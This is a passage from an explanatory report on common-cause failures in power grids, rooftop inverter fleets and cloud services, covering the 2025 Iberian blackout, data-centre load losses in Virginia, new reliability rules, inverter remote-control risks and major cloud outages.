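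Automatic defences then cut off customers to slow the fall in frequency. This could not stop the blackout, because the grid's voltage was too high and removing demand raises it further. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada plants disconnected, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco also disconnected.

ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The blackout resembles Perrow's normal accident but does not quite meet his definition, because many protection settings differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of plants disconnecting as voltage rose.

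Spain's links to its neighbours could not have prevented the Iberian blackout. Spain had enough energy but could not control its voltage, which operators have to do near the problem because reactive power travels badly over long distances. Texas, by contrast, was short of energy, which a neighbour can send. When Spain's links disconnected, they confined the failure to the peninsula, and the rest of Europe was undisturbed apart from a small area of southern France.

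The same lines then helped with the restart. A power station normally needs electricity from outside to start its pumps and controls, and only some can make a "black start" without it. Spain had power from France again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and from Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric stations made black starts. Portugal had to rely on two black-start plants because Spain, its only neighbour on the grid, was blacked out. The first of these plants succeeded only after 16:00. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00. The panel wants black-start plants tested every three years, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

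The Texas grid came close to needing a restart with almost no outside help. Its frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and after nine minutes many generators would have disconnected automatically. Most of the plants ERCOT was counting on for a black start also had problems during the storm.

Direct-current links may avoid part of the trade-off. They convert the power at both ends, so the two grids don't have to be synchronised, and the flow follows an instruction instead of shifting by itself when something breaks. Texas's few links to the eastern grid are direct-current. The state could import far more power through such lines without being drawn into its neighbours' cascading failures, although the converters are expensive. But direct current doesn't help if the instruction is wrong. During the Iberian collapse, the direct-current line to France was on a fixed setting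 and kept exporting power from Spain for a few seconds after the alternating-current lines had disconnected.

### Separating on purpose

Islanding is the separation of part of a grid so that it runs on its own, either by plan or because of a fault. A microgrid is a small area, such as a campus or a military base, with enough generation and control equipment to island when necessary. Islanding offers some of the benefits of both interconnected and separate grids, because the area shares power on ordinary days and runs on its own in an emergency. It requires four operations, each of which can fail.

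Before an area can separate from a failing main grid, a controller has to detect the failure, usually from the grid's voltage, its frequency and how quickly the frequency is changing. If the settings are too sensitive, the area disconnects during every minor dip, and if they are too slow, it blacks out too. Small generators also have to detect when they are powering an unintended island, because repair crews may assume that its wires are dead. The main American standard, IEEE 1547, requires them to shut off within two seconds.

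A campus with one cable to the grid can easily separate by opening a switch. On a large network, engineers have to choose a boundary that leaves supply and demand nearly equal on each side and keeps together the generators that are still synchronized. The best boundary depends on how power is flowing at the time, so a plan drawn up for a summer afternoon may be wrong on a winter night.

The island has to match generation to demand almost immediately. Suppose it needs 100 megawatts, its generators supply 80, and their spinning parts hold enough energy to run the island for four seconds. Frequency will start to fall at 1.5 hertz a second, dropping from 60 to 59 hertz in about two-thirds of a second. Relays therefore have to disconnect a fifth of the demand before a person could react. If the island has too much generation, its frequency rises instead.

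Finally, the operators have to reconnect the separated parts of the grid. Their frequency, voltage and timing must match before the switch closes, or the jolt can damage generators. If too many customers return at once, demand may overwhelm the restored supply.

The continental European grid split into three islands by accident on 4 November 2006. A German operator had switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass, and other lines then overloaded. The western island was short of about 9,000 megawatts, and relays automatically cut off more than 15 million households. The north-eastern island had a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts. All three islands kept operating, and operators reconnected them in 38 minutes. The automatic cuts seriously harmed the households that lost power, but they probably prevented a much larger and longer blackout.

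Microgrids have also worked in disasters. After the earthquake of March 2011, an experimental microgrid in Sendai, Japan, kept supplying a hospital while the surrounding city was without power. Its gas engines stopped at first, so batteries powered the most important equipment until staff restarted the engines the next day, which was possible only because the gas pipeline had survived. In Texas in 2021, the gas supply failed along with the grid, so a gas-fired microgrid there could have failed from the same cause.

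Cost limits how far microgrids can spread. At $3 million per megawatt, roughly the middle of the range that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found in 2018, a microgrid that lasts twenty years costs $150,000 a year per megawatt before interest. If it prevents five hours of outages a year, that is $30,000 for each megawatt-hour that would have been lost. Texas's cap on wholesale prices in 2021, set partly as an estimate of what avoiding an outage was worth, was $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A microgrid may well be worth the cost to a hospital, but probably not to a street of houses unless the equipment also earns money on ordinary days. Keeping critical services running through blackouts is therefore easier to justify than giving everyone a microgrid, and Brummitt and colleagues argue that it should compete for money with preventing blackouts, since blackouts will happen anyway.

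### Data centres that disconnect together

A data centre already behaves rather like a microgrid. When the supply looks unreliable, its controls disconnect it and run it on batteries and diesel generators. This protects the computers, but it can also remove a large amount of demand from the grid at once.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment switched the line off and then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, a common practice because most faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, and NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, disappeared, though utility equipment had not disconnected any of it.

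Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations. Each load point lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, with an average of 25 megawatts. The largest was less than 6 per cent of the total, so no single building could explain the loss.

When NERC asked the owners what had happened, it found that many sites had controls that counted voltage dips. These typically switched a site to back-up power after three dips within a minute, and the site then stayed off the grid until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came sixteen seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at once. Some other sites had diesel systems that start at the first dip and also require someone to reconnect the site by hand.

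At most four of the six dips fell within any single minute. Sites set to disconnect at the fourth dip within a minute would have left about five seconds later than they did, but sites set to disconnect at the fifth would have stayed connected. A longer pause between the utility's attempts to reconnect the line could also have kept sites connected.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the counting and the reconnecting, neither of which was faulty by itself. This makes the event a good small example of Perrow's interactive complexity. It is also a common-cause failure, because dozens of sites shared nearly the same setting. The sites were also close together, in an area where voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Because a voltage dip weakens with distance, spreading the sites across several states would have helped, but dividing the same load among twice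 as many buildings in the same county would not have.

The event did little harm. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, voltage rose by 7 per cent at most, and operators brought both back to normal. A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025.

A much larger loss of demand occurred on 22 July 2026. A wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in the area, apparently because badly tightened bolts had overheated the connection. Demand fell by 2,970 megawatts and then by another 1,099, for a net drop of about 3,800, according to the utility Dominion and Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). That was nearly 4 per cent of the demand served by PJM, the regional grid operator. PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits.

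PJM says that the first group of data centres raised the voltage when it disconnected, and that the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect. Dominion's timeline suggests that counting may have contributed again, because the line had reconnected to the fault twice in the fifteen seconds before the second loss. If PJM is right, the mechanism resembles the one in Spain, where each disconnection raised the voltage and triggered the next, although in Virginia the sequence stopped after two steps.

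PJM now serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. If the same share that disconnected in July 2026 disconnected from a total of 40,000 megawatts, the loss would be about 15,000 megawatts. A single fault would probably not reach so many sites unless the new ones were just as tightly clustered, so planners have a reason to consider where they are built.

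### New rules for computing sites

NERC first recommended better practices and found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for these customers. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which set out seven "essential actions", such as collecting data on protection settings and recording how sites respond to faults. It was the third such alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Companies had to report what they were doing, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions.

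NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to loads dropping or oscillating within seconds, which leaves operators almost no time to respond. The oscillations are a different problem from the Virginia losses. A single large building can cause oscillations when thousands of chips training one AI model pause and resume together.

Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC, which it oversees, to submit binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The drafts (NERC, 2026) cover connection studies, operating data and the coordination of protective equipment. They passed their final ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). They do not yet specify which dips a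 data centre must stay connected during, but NERC expects to add that in 2027.

Others have moved faster. Texas's utility commission approved ride-through rules that took effect in August 2026, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). PJM's staff compared these rules with other requirements in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). PJM filed its own proposal with FERC on 16 November (PJM, 2026).

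| Rule-maker | What it asks of data centres | Existing sites | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Stay connected through specified dips and recover at least 90 per cent of demand quickly | Exempts many sites approved or under contract before 14 November 2025 | In force, with part of the rule fully enforced only from 2028 |
| Dominion (Virginia) | Ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50–70 milliseconds | Not specified | Utility requirement |
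| PJM | Ride through specified voltage and frequency changes (sites of 50 megawatts or more) | One year to comply | Proposed to start on 16 January 2027 |
| NERC, first standards | Data, studies and coordination, but no ride-through minimum (sites of 50 megawatts or more) | Covered | Awaiting FERC |

Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted their proposals to FERC in November. The Texas exemption leaves out many of the sites that could already disconnect together. PJM's proposal is stronger because it covers these sites, and PJM believes compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event.

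Two details could weaken the new rules. The version that Egan and Choi presented in September specified how deep and how long a dip sites must survive, but not how many dips in a row, although the number of dips caused most of the loss in 2024. Dominion's requirement covers repeated dips. The 50-megawatt threshold may also miss many sites. The average load point in the 2024 event lost only 25 megawatts, though a site may have several load points. A developer could also keep each site just below the threshold, as a chemical company can with its stocks.

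A uniform rule can also cause many installations to disconnect at once. Germany once required solar panels to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few panels, but by 2011 so many had the same setting that disconnecting together could have destabilised the European grid, and the government had roughly 300,000 installations modified. Similarly, if every data centre in Virginia is set to stay connected only for the minimum disturbance required, a slightly worse dip could disconnect them all. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring sites to wait for different lengths of time beyond the minimum before disconnecting, and to reconnect in stages. PJM plans to set limits in early 2027 on how quickly large computing sites may change their demand.

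## Small energy devices under one remote controller

The data centres in Virginia disconnected together because they shared a setting. Solar panels, batteries and car chargers in people's homes can also disconnect together if they share a controller, like the thousand garage batteries. Suppose 300,000 homes with 5 kilowatts of solar panels each replace a power station of 1,500 megawatts. If 2 per cent of the home systems break down each year, the grid loses about 16 systems, or 80 kilowatts, on an average day. But one faulty command from a shared server on a sunny afternoon removes as much power as the failure of the old power station would have.

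### From the cloud service to the roof

*Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), calls the inverter the "brain" of a solar or battery installation. The inverter turns the direct current from a panel or battery into the alternating current the grid uses. It also sets how much power the system sends out, helps hold the voltage steady, and disconnects when the grid's voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range.

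The engineering consultancy DNV traced how commands reach solar inverters in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's association. A rooftop inverter usually connects through the home's router or a SIM card to a cloud service that the manufacturer runs. It uploads readings, which the owner sees in an app and the installer on a website, and receives commands along the same path. Other companies generally connect to the manufacturer's cloud service instead of the inverter, so the manufacturer controls what each of them may do. A remote user with full access can switch the inverter off, change its output or grid settings, and replace its software. The manufacturer usually loses direct access to inverters at large solar parks once the plant is running, but keeps direct access to rooftop inverters.

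A virtual power plant is a group of such devices that one company runs as if they were a single power station. The company forecasts how much each home will generate and use, sells the spare capacity, and tells each battery when to charge or discharge. If an AI system makes the forecasts and chooses the commands, it centrally controls equipment in thousands of homes. In a July 2025 test, more than 100,000 home batteries in California, run by several companies, supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours, according to the consultancy Brattle.

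Manufacturers want remote access to fix faults and security holes without sending a technician to every house, and some limit the warranty on inverters that are offline. Virtual power plants need it to earn money by changing when devices use or supply power. Grid operators increasingly need it to reduce solar output when there is more than the grid can use. Leaving control to the owners can also cause problems. In 2023 some solar customers in Romania used installers' log-ins to turn off a voltage function, which let them sell more power but stopped the utility from cutting their output when the grid's voltage was high.

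### The 3,000-megawatt yardstick

Grid operators in continental Europe keep reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, as much as two very large power stations produce. 600,000 inverters supplying 5 kilowatts each add up to the same amount. A single controller that can switch off more than that could cause a larger loss than the reserves are meant to cover.

Batteries in fewer homes could do the same damage. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts changes the balance by 10 kilowatts, so 300,000 of them are enough. About 273,000 car chargers of 11 kilowatts are also enough if they all start at once.

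DNV estimated how much inverter capacity each manufacturer could control by counting the inverters shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023 and assuming that 70 per cent were accessible. It concluded that 13 manufacturers could each control more than 5,000 megawatts and that seven of them could control more than 10,000. Its published shipment figures instead put 12 manufacturers above 5,000 megawatts and six above 10,000, though 13 exceed 3,000.

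The estimate is probably too high for any one moment. It includes large solar parks, and panels across a continent never all produce at full power at once. About 65 per cent of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs. The last column below includes only that share, at an assumed output of half its capacity.

| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (megawatts) | If 70 per cent is reachable | Rooftops only, at half output |
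|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114,000 | 80,000 | 26,000 |
| Sungrow | 54,000 | 38,000 | 12,000 |
| SMA | 30,000 | 21,000 | 6,800 |
| SolarEdge | 25,000 | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| GoodWe | 17,000 | 12,000 | 3,900 |
| Fronius | 17,000 | 12,000 | 3,900 |
| Growatt | 13,000 | 9,100 | 3,000 |

Six manufacturers are still clearly above the yardstick. The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on the same rooftop share for every manufacturer, although some sell mainly to large solar parks.

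Losing more than 3,000 megawatts at once would not necessarily cause a blackout. When two French nuclear reactors stopped simultaneously in 2023, the grid lost 2,660 megawatts and its frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz. The grid starts disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz. If the frequency kept falling in proportion to the loss, it would take a loss of about 22,000 megawatts to reach that level, but the proportion no longer holds once the reserves run out. DNV guesses that a sudden loss of 10,000 megawatts would most likely start a cascade, and says a better figure needs more research.

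Voltage can cause trouble even when the amount of power involved is well below the yardstick. The first three groups of plants to disconnect in Spain's April 2025 blackout together supplied only about 2,000 megawatts. DNV's simulations also showed this risk. Its main concern was that inverters could all switch suddenly between raising and lowering the voltage, which could make other generators disconnect. DNV left the details out of the public version of its report for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check them.

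Counting by manufacturer may also miss some of the concentration, because one cloud service can manage solar equipment of many brands. Solarman, one such service, has access to roughly 200,000 megawatts worldwide. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws in it that would have let an intruder take over any account. The same failure can therefore affect households with different brands of inverter.

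### The attack on Poland's energy plants

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms and at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer attacks, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms, the attackers wrecked devices that carry readings and commands between each site and the grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attack.

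The electricity supply held partly because the farms could run without the link. The attackers had enough access that they might have stopped generation too, but according to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms at once would not have endangered Poland's grid. The farms would have needed to average 100 megawatts each to reach the European yardstick of 3,000 megawatts.

Dispersal therefore limited the damage, but the attackers still hit about thirty sites in a day because the farms used similar equipment with similar weaknesses. This is an example of a high common-cause share. Some sites had set up their control computers differently from the rest, and the attackers tried to damage those computers too but failed.

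Attackers caused more disruption at a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The staff reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers did not lose heating.

Rooftop inverters have no staff on site to repair them after an attack. DNV cites tests of five inverters by the US standards institute NIST, in which only one could restore its settings from a back-up. The others would each need a visit from a technician. If an attack corrupted 600,000 inverters and 1,000 technicians each repaired five a day, the work would take 120 days. Repairing one large power station may also be slow, but it doesn't require access to 600,000 homes.

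### Inverters that a manufacturer switched off

A manufacturer can remotely disable devices it has sold without hacking into them. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. The incident led to a commercial dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Owners had reported an on-screen message saying that the inverter was not allowed in their country, which suggests that Deye was enforcing its sales territories. Reuters could not determine how many inverters had stopped or whether any grid was affected.

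This is weak evidence about the danger to grids, but good evidence that a company can control inverters remotely and might use that control for ordinary business reasons. The inverters were spread over several countries, but the distance between them did not protect their owners.

### Limits inside the device

Limits that protect individual houses do not protect the grid, which needs a limit on how fast many devices can act together. DNV recommends random delays for some commands. If each of 600,000 inverters waited a random time of up to ten minutes before carrying out a shutdown command, the grid would lose about 300 megawatts a minute instead of 3,000 megawatts at once. That would give operators time to start other generators or cancel the command.

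A delay like this reduces coordination only slightly. A battery that starts five minutes late on average misses about 8 per cent of an hour's sales, and less if the virtual power plant sends the command early. The services that need a response within seconds do not require a remote command, because an inverter can measure the grid's frequency itself and adjust its output.

Another possibility is to limit how much a command can change a device's power use. Since 2024, German grid operators have been able to reduce the power of newly installed car chargers and heat pumps when the local grid is overloaded, but only down to 4.2 kilowatts. Cutting an 11-kilowatt charger to that level removes 6.8 kilowatts, so changing demand by 3,000 megawatts would take about 441,000 chargers, compared with 273,000 if the operators could switch them off. The virtual power plant loses some of its flexible demand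 while the limit applies.

Malicious software could remove either kind of limit. DNV therefore proposes putting the functions that control power output in a protected part of the inverter's hardware, which ordinary updates cannot alter. Most existing inverters would need new hardware for this, so the change would protect new installations first.

The device also needs a safe way to behave when it loses contact with the server. The Polish farms show why it can be useful to keep running, as do two attacks, in 2022 and 2023, on companies that serviced German wind turbines. Both companies cut their remote connections, and the turbines kept running. The choice is less obvious for a home battery. If 300,000 batteries are charging at 5 kilowatts each and all stop when the server fails, 1,500 megawatts of demand disappears at once. The batteries should finish their current schedule and then change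 over gradually, at slightly different times. This loses only the coordination the server would have added during the outage.

### Caps on capacity per controller

Large power stations have separate control systems, and few stations exceed 1,500 megawatts, which used to limit how much capacity could be lost through any one control system. DNV recommends restoring that limit by capping the capacity that one system can control. A company could run more than the cap, but only through isolated systems with no common cause of failure. At a cap of 1,500 megawatts, Huawei would need more than fifty systems for the 80,000 megawatts it may be able to reach.

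Virtual power plants would lose little under a cap of that size. If the forecast for each home is typically wrong by 1 kilowatt, and the errors are independent, the combined error for 300,000 homes is only about 0.55 megawatts, or less than 0.04 per cent of 1,500 megawatts. A larger group would gain almost nothing more from averaging and, as with shared reserves, could not average out errors caused by regional weather. If a separate controller costs $5 million a year to run, each home's share is only about $17 a year.

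Deciding what to count toward the cap is harder. Two virtual power plants of 1,400 megawatts each are both under the cap, but if their customers all own the same brand of inverter, the manufacturer's server can reach all 2,800 megawatts. A cap would have to apply separately to manufacturers, virtual power plants and platforms like Solarman, and regulators do not yet oversee all of them. Germany treats an operator as critical infrastructure above 104 megawatts, or about 21,000 rooftop solar systems. DNV found that many manufacturers and installers have access to more capacity than such thresholds, but the rules do not cover them because they do not count as operators.

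### Who approves commands and updates

Under another of DNV's proposals, only a regulated company could start or stop an inverter or change its output, and it might need the local grid operator's permission. The manufacturer could still monitor the inverter and send updates, but the regulated company could cut that connection in an emergency. The proposal would have stopped a manufacturer from simply switching inverters off, but it would create a new concentration of control if one company approved commands for a whole country. Germany could divide the work among its more than 800 municipal utilities, but DNV doubts that the small ones could manage it.

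Updates are a harder problem, because new software can change everything the inverter does. DNV wants manufacturers to send updates in batches, so that people can stop a bad update before it spreads. If no batch exceeded 3,000 megawatts, Huawei would need 27 batches to cover 80,000 megawatts. At one batch a day, the last inverters would wait almost four weeks, which is a long time if the update repairs a serious security hole. With batches, people would catch ordinary mistakes but could miss malicious code that stays inactive until a set date.

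Independent inspectors might find such code by reviewing each update before release. DNV considers this ineffective for routine updates because it is expensive, delays urgent repairs, and may still miss carefully hidden code. DNV proposes that manufacturers outside trusted countries deposit their source code with a third party, who could examine it if a crisis warranted it.

### Bans and other rules

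Lithuania has the most direct rule on remote control. Manufacturers from countries it considers high-risk may not control or update plants above 100 kilowatts. The rule has covered new plants since May 2025 and existing ones since May 2026. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but another company must maintain and update them.

The European Union has instead put conditions on its funding. In April 2026 the Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The restriction extends to the converters in large battery plants, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026). In September the Commission refused to delay the 1 November deadline for projects connected to the EU grid, as Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported.

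The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) stopped authorising new foreign-made inverter models in July, after security agencies warned that foreign companies might "turn off the inverters". In August the FCC narrowed the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and can connect to a network. Models it had already authorised can still receive software updates that protect consumers.

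| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves out | Coordination lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Direct remote control by manufacturers from high-risk countries | Plants of 100 kilowatts or less | Little, since another company can pass on commands |
| European Union | Inverters from four countries in EU-funded projects | Most rooftops, and projects without EU money | None directly |
| United States | New foreign-made models with network connections | Models already authorised, and those that count as American-made | None directly |
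| India (2025) | Subsidised rooftop inverters may send data only to servers in India | How much one company controls | Companies cannot pool the data on servers abroad |

None of the four limits how much capacity one controller can command. The European rule also falls mainly on the wrong equipment. Analysts in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) expect it to affect about 20 per cent of projects, mostly large solar parks. Manufacturers usually have no direct access to these parks after commissioning, and professional operators manage their security. The American exemptions have a similar weakness. Foreign manufacturers can win approval by committing to produce in the United States, according to *It Happened*, an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives. Approval therefore depends on the factory's location rather than the inverter's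 security.

These bans require little coordination, so their main drawbacks are higher costs and slower construction. The IEA estimates that avoiding high-risk suppliers adds just under 2 per cent to the cost of a large European solar project. For small systems, it adds 3 to 4 per cent with ordinary inverters but about 20 per cent with hybrid ones, which also manage a battery. On a 5-kilowatt system that costs $5,000, that is less than $200 with an ordinary inverter and about $1,000 with a hybrid one. A ban would therefore be most expensive for homes with batteries, where a remote controller can do the most. The rule may also slow construction. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects at least 5 per cent fewer solar and storage installations in central and eastern Europe through 2030, according to Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie*.

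Some in the industry think a manufacturer's nationality is a distraction. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) argues that once attackers are inside a plant, it hardly matters where the inverter came from. The attack in Poland supports this, since the wrecked controllers were made by Hitachi and Mikronika, a Polish company.

The argument is weaker against a manufacturer that cooperates with its government and doesn't need to break in. DNV scored each threat from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, and multiplied the three. Deliberate misuse by a manufacturer scored 25, with the maximum for impact and ease but the minimum for likelihood. Outsiders stealing a manufacturer's access scored 36. DNV puts both in its "high" category and treats scores within a category as equivalent, which is sensible because the likelihoods are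 guesses.

*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would let the Commission name individual high-risk suppliers instead of whole countries. SMA, a German company, would still have access to perhaps 21,000 megawatts, seven times the loss that grid operators plan for.

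## Cloud services: many buildings running the same software

The server that sends commands to thousands of rooftop inverters may run on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies own data centres on several continents, so a single fire or flood could destroy only a small part of what they run. But many of the buildings run the same software, and a provider can sometimes change it in all of them within minutes.

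### From Windows to CrowdStrike

Perrow complained in 2007 that the software industry only looked deconcentrated. The US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security depended heavily on Microsoft's products, and business software from other companies was increasingly tied to Windows. Some of that software ran parts of critical infrastructure. He thought more variety in operating systems would let infrastructure owners choose more reliable and secure suppliers.

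Dan Geer and six other security researchers had already made a stronger version of the argument in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003). They described Windows as a monoculture, a farming term for a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Most of the world's computers ran Windows and shared its faults, so the same worm could infect most of them at the same time.

In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 computers it would infect. It also entered a network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where it disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down at the time.

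Variety has a drawback for security, though. An intruder who needs only one way into a network can choose the weakest of several systems, and the owner has to keep all of them up to date.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty data file for its Falcon program, which watches computers for intruders. The file made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. This crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million computers by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

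Macs and Linux computers running Falcon kept working, as Geer and his colleagues would have predicted. But the defect was in CrowdStrike's product and affected less than 1 per cent of Windows computers. The damage came from many airlines, hospitals and banks having bought the same security program, a concentration that counting operating systems would not have revealed.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, but sent data files like this one to all customers at once. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

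### Regions, zones and cells

Cloud providers divide their services into regions. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as London or northern Virginia. It usually contains at least three zones, each with its own buildings, power and cooling. The zones are far enough apart that one fire should not reach two of them, but close enough to exchange data in a few milliseconds.

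A cell is a division in the software, a complete copy of a service that handles a fixed share of the customers. With 20 cells, a fault triggered by one customer's data should affect only 5 per cent of customers.

Overlapping the cells can reduce the damage further. Suppose a service has eight servers and each customer uses two of them. If the servers were split into four fixed pairs, each pair would serve a quarter of the customers, and one customer's faulty data could cut off that whole quarter. But eight servers can form 28 different pairs, and if the provider spreads customers over all of them, only about one customer in 28 loses both servers. The others still have at least one working server, which can keep serving them if it can carry the extra work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this shuffle sharding. It doesn't protect against a defect that all eight servers share.

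When a zone fails, the provider's software sends that zone's traffic to the others, which need spare capacity to handle it. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the other two has to carry 50 per cent more. Surviving the loss of one of N zones takes N/(N−1) times the capacity that the work itself needs, which is twice as much with two zones, 1.5 times with three and 1.25 times with five.

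Providers also release changes in stages. They install an update on a few machines, watch for errors, and then move on to larger groups. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes this process at the Microsoft service of that name, which receives web traffic for Microsoft and its customers at more than 200 sites. New software took two to three weeks to reach every site. Changes to a customer's own settings, such as a rule to block an attacker, went through their stages in five to ten minutes, because customers expect them to take effect quickly.

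Staging catches only defects that become apparent before the release is complete. Suppose a defect does harm only under conditions that arise together once every 100 days on average. The chance that they arise during a three-week release is at most about 19 per cent. If they don't, every machine gets the defect, and β, the common-cause share, is close to 1 for the failures the defect causes.

### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

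In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its package of office services. The update fixed an earlier problem but introduced a defect. Under heavy load, processes on a server could wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report, says that Microsoft had run its load tests only on older, weaker machines, which were less susceptible. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks without finding the defect, and the update then ran worldwide without trouble until November.

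About fifteen hours before the main outage, a fault affected Teams, Microsoft's program for messages and meetings. Microsoft has two gateway systems with different designs, and Teams switched from one to the other, as it normally does after such a fault. The second system also served Exchange Online, the company's email service. The extra load made the defect more likely to take effect, and a few servers in some regions began to fail.

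Nearly 14 per cent of this system's capacity was already out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated problem the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance.

Then North American traffic approached its daily peak. At about 11:20 a.m. New York time, engineers received an urgent alert about Exchange Online. As servers stalled, Microsoft's software automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, which then stalled too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. The rest would have needed to carry at least five times their usual share of the traffic.

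Microsoft says that without the defect, the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak would have been harmless together. As a hypothetical example, suppose peak traffic normally uses 70 per cent of capacity and Teams adds a tenth to the traffic. The Teams traffic alone would raise the load to 77 per cent, and the capacity lost to maintenance alone would raise it to 81 per cent. Together they would raise it to 90 per cent, which servers without the defect could handle. If the defect makes servers stall above 85 per cent, only the combination starts a cascade, in which each stalled server adds to the load on the others.

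With these numbers, the gateways could have prevented the cascade by turning away about 5 per cent of requests, but Microsoft's software kept trying to serve them all. Cutting off some customers around Cleveland might similarly have stopped the 2003 blackout.

Microsoft had also left gaps between capacity units (groups of servers) to keep a failure in one region from reaching the next. The gaps did not stop the cascade either, which the preliminary report attributes to "a separate issue".

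Engineers took about three hours to establish that the remaining servers were overloaded because others had disappeared, not because traffic had grown. Servers returned to service stalled again as soon as traffic reached them. The engineers had to restart each affected server, install the repair, and then restart it again. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the outage lasted about 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories. Microsoft lost no business email, and it ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause.

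Having servers all over the world gave almost no protection, because they all had the defect and could receive one another's traffic. Switching between the two gateway systems added to the overload, but having two also let Teams and the file service SharePoint later move their traffic off the failing one and partly recover before email did.

This was close to a normal accident in Perrow's sense, although better load tests might have found the defect in July.

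### AWS and Azure in October 2025

A year earlier, a failure at AWS began in a system that engineers had spread over three zones. Many AWS services in northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB, which computers find by looking up a list of network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program wrote plans for this list and three copies of a second program, one in each zone, applied them. If one zone failed, the copies in the other two could continue.

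Late on 19 October, one copy became unusually slow. Another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but that check was out of date by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address, so it overwrote the newer plan. The other copy then deleted this old plan, which left the list empty and in a state that no copy could repair.

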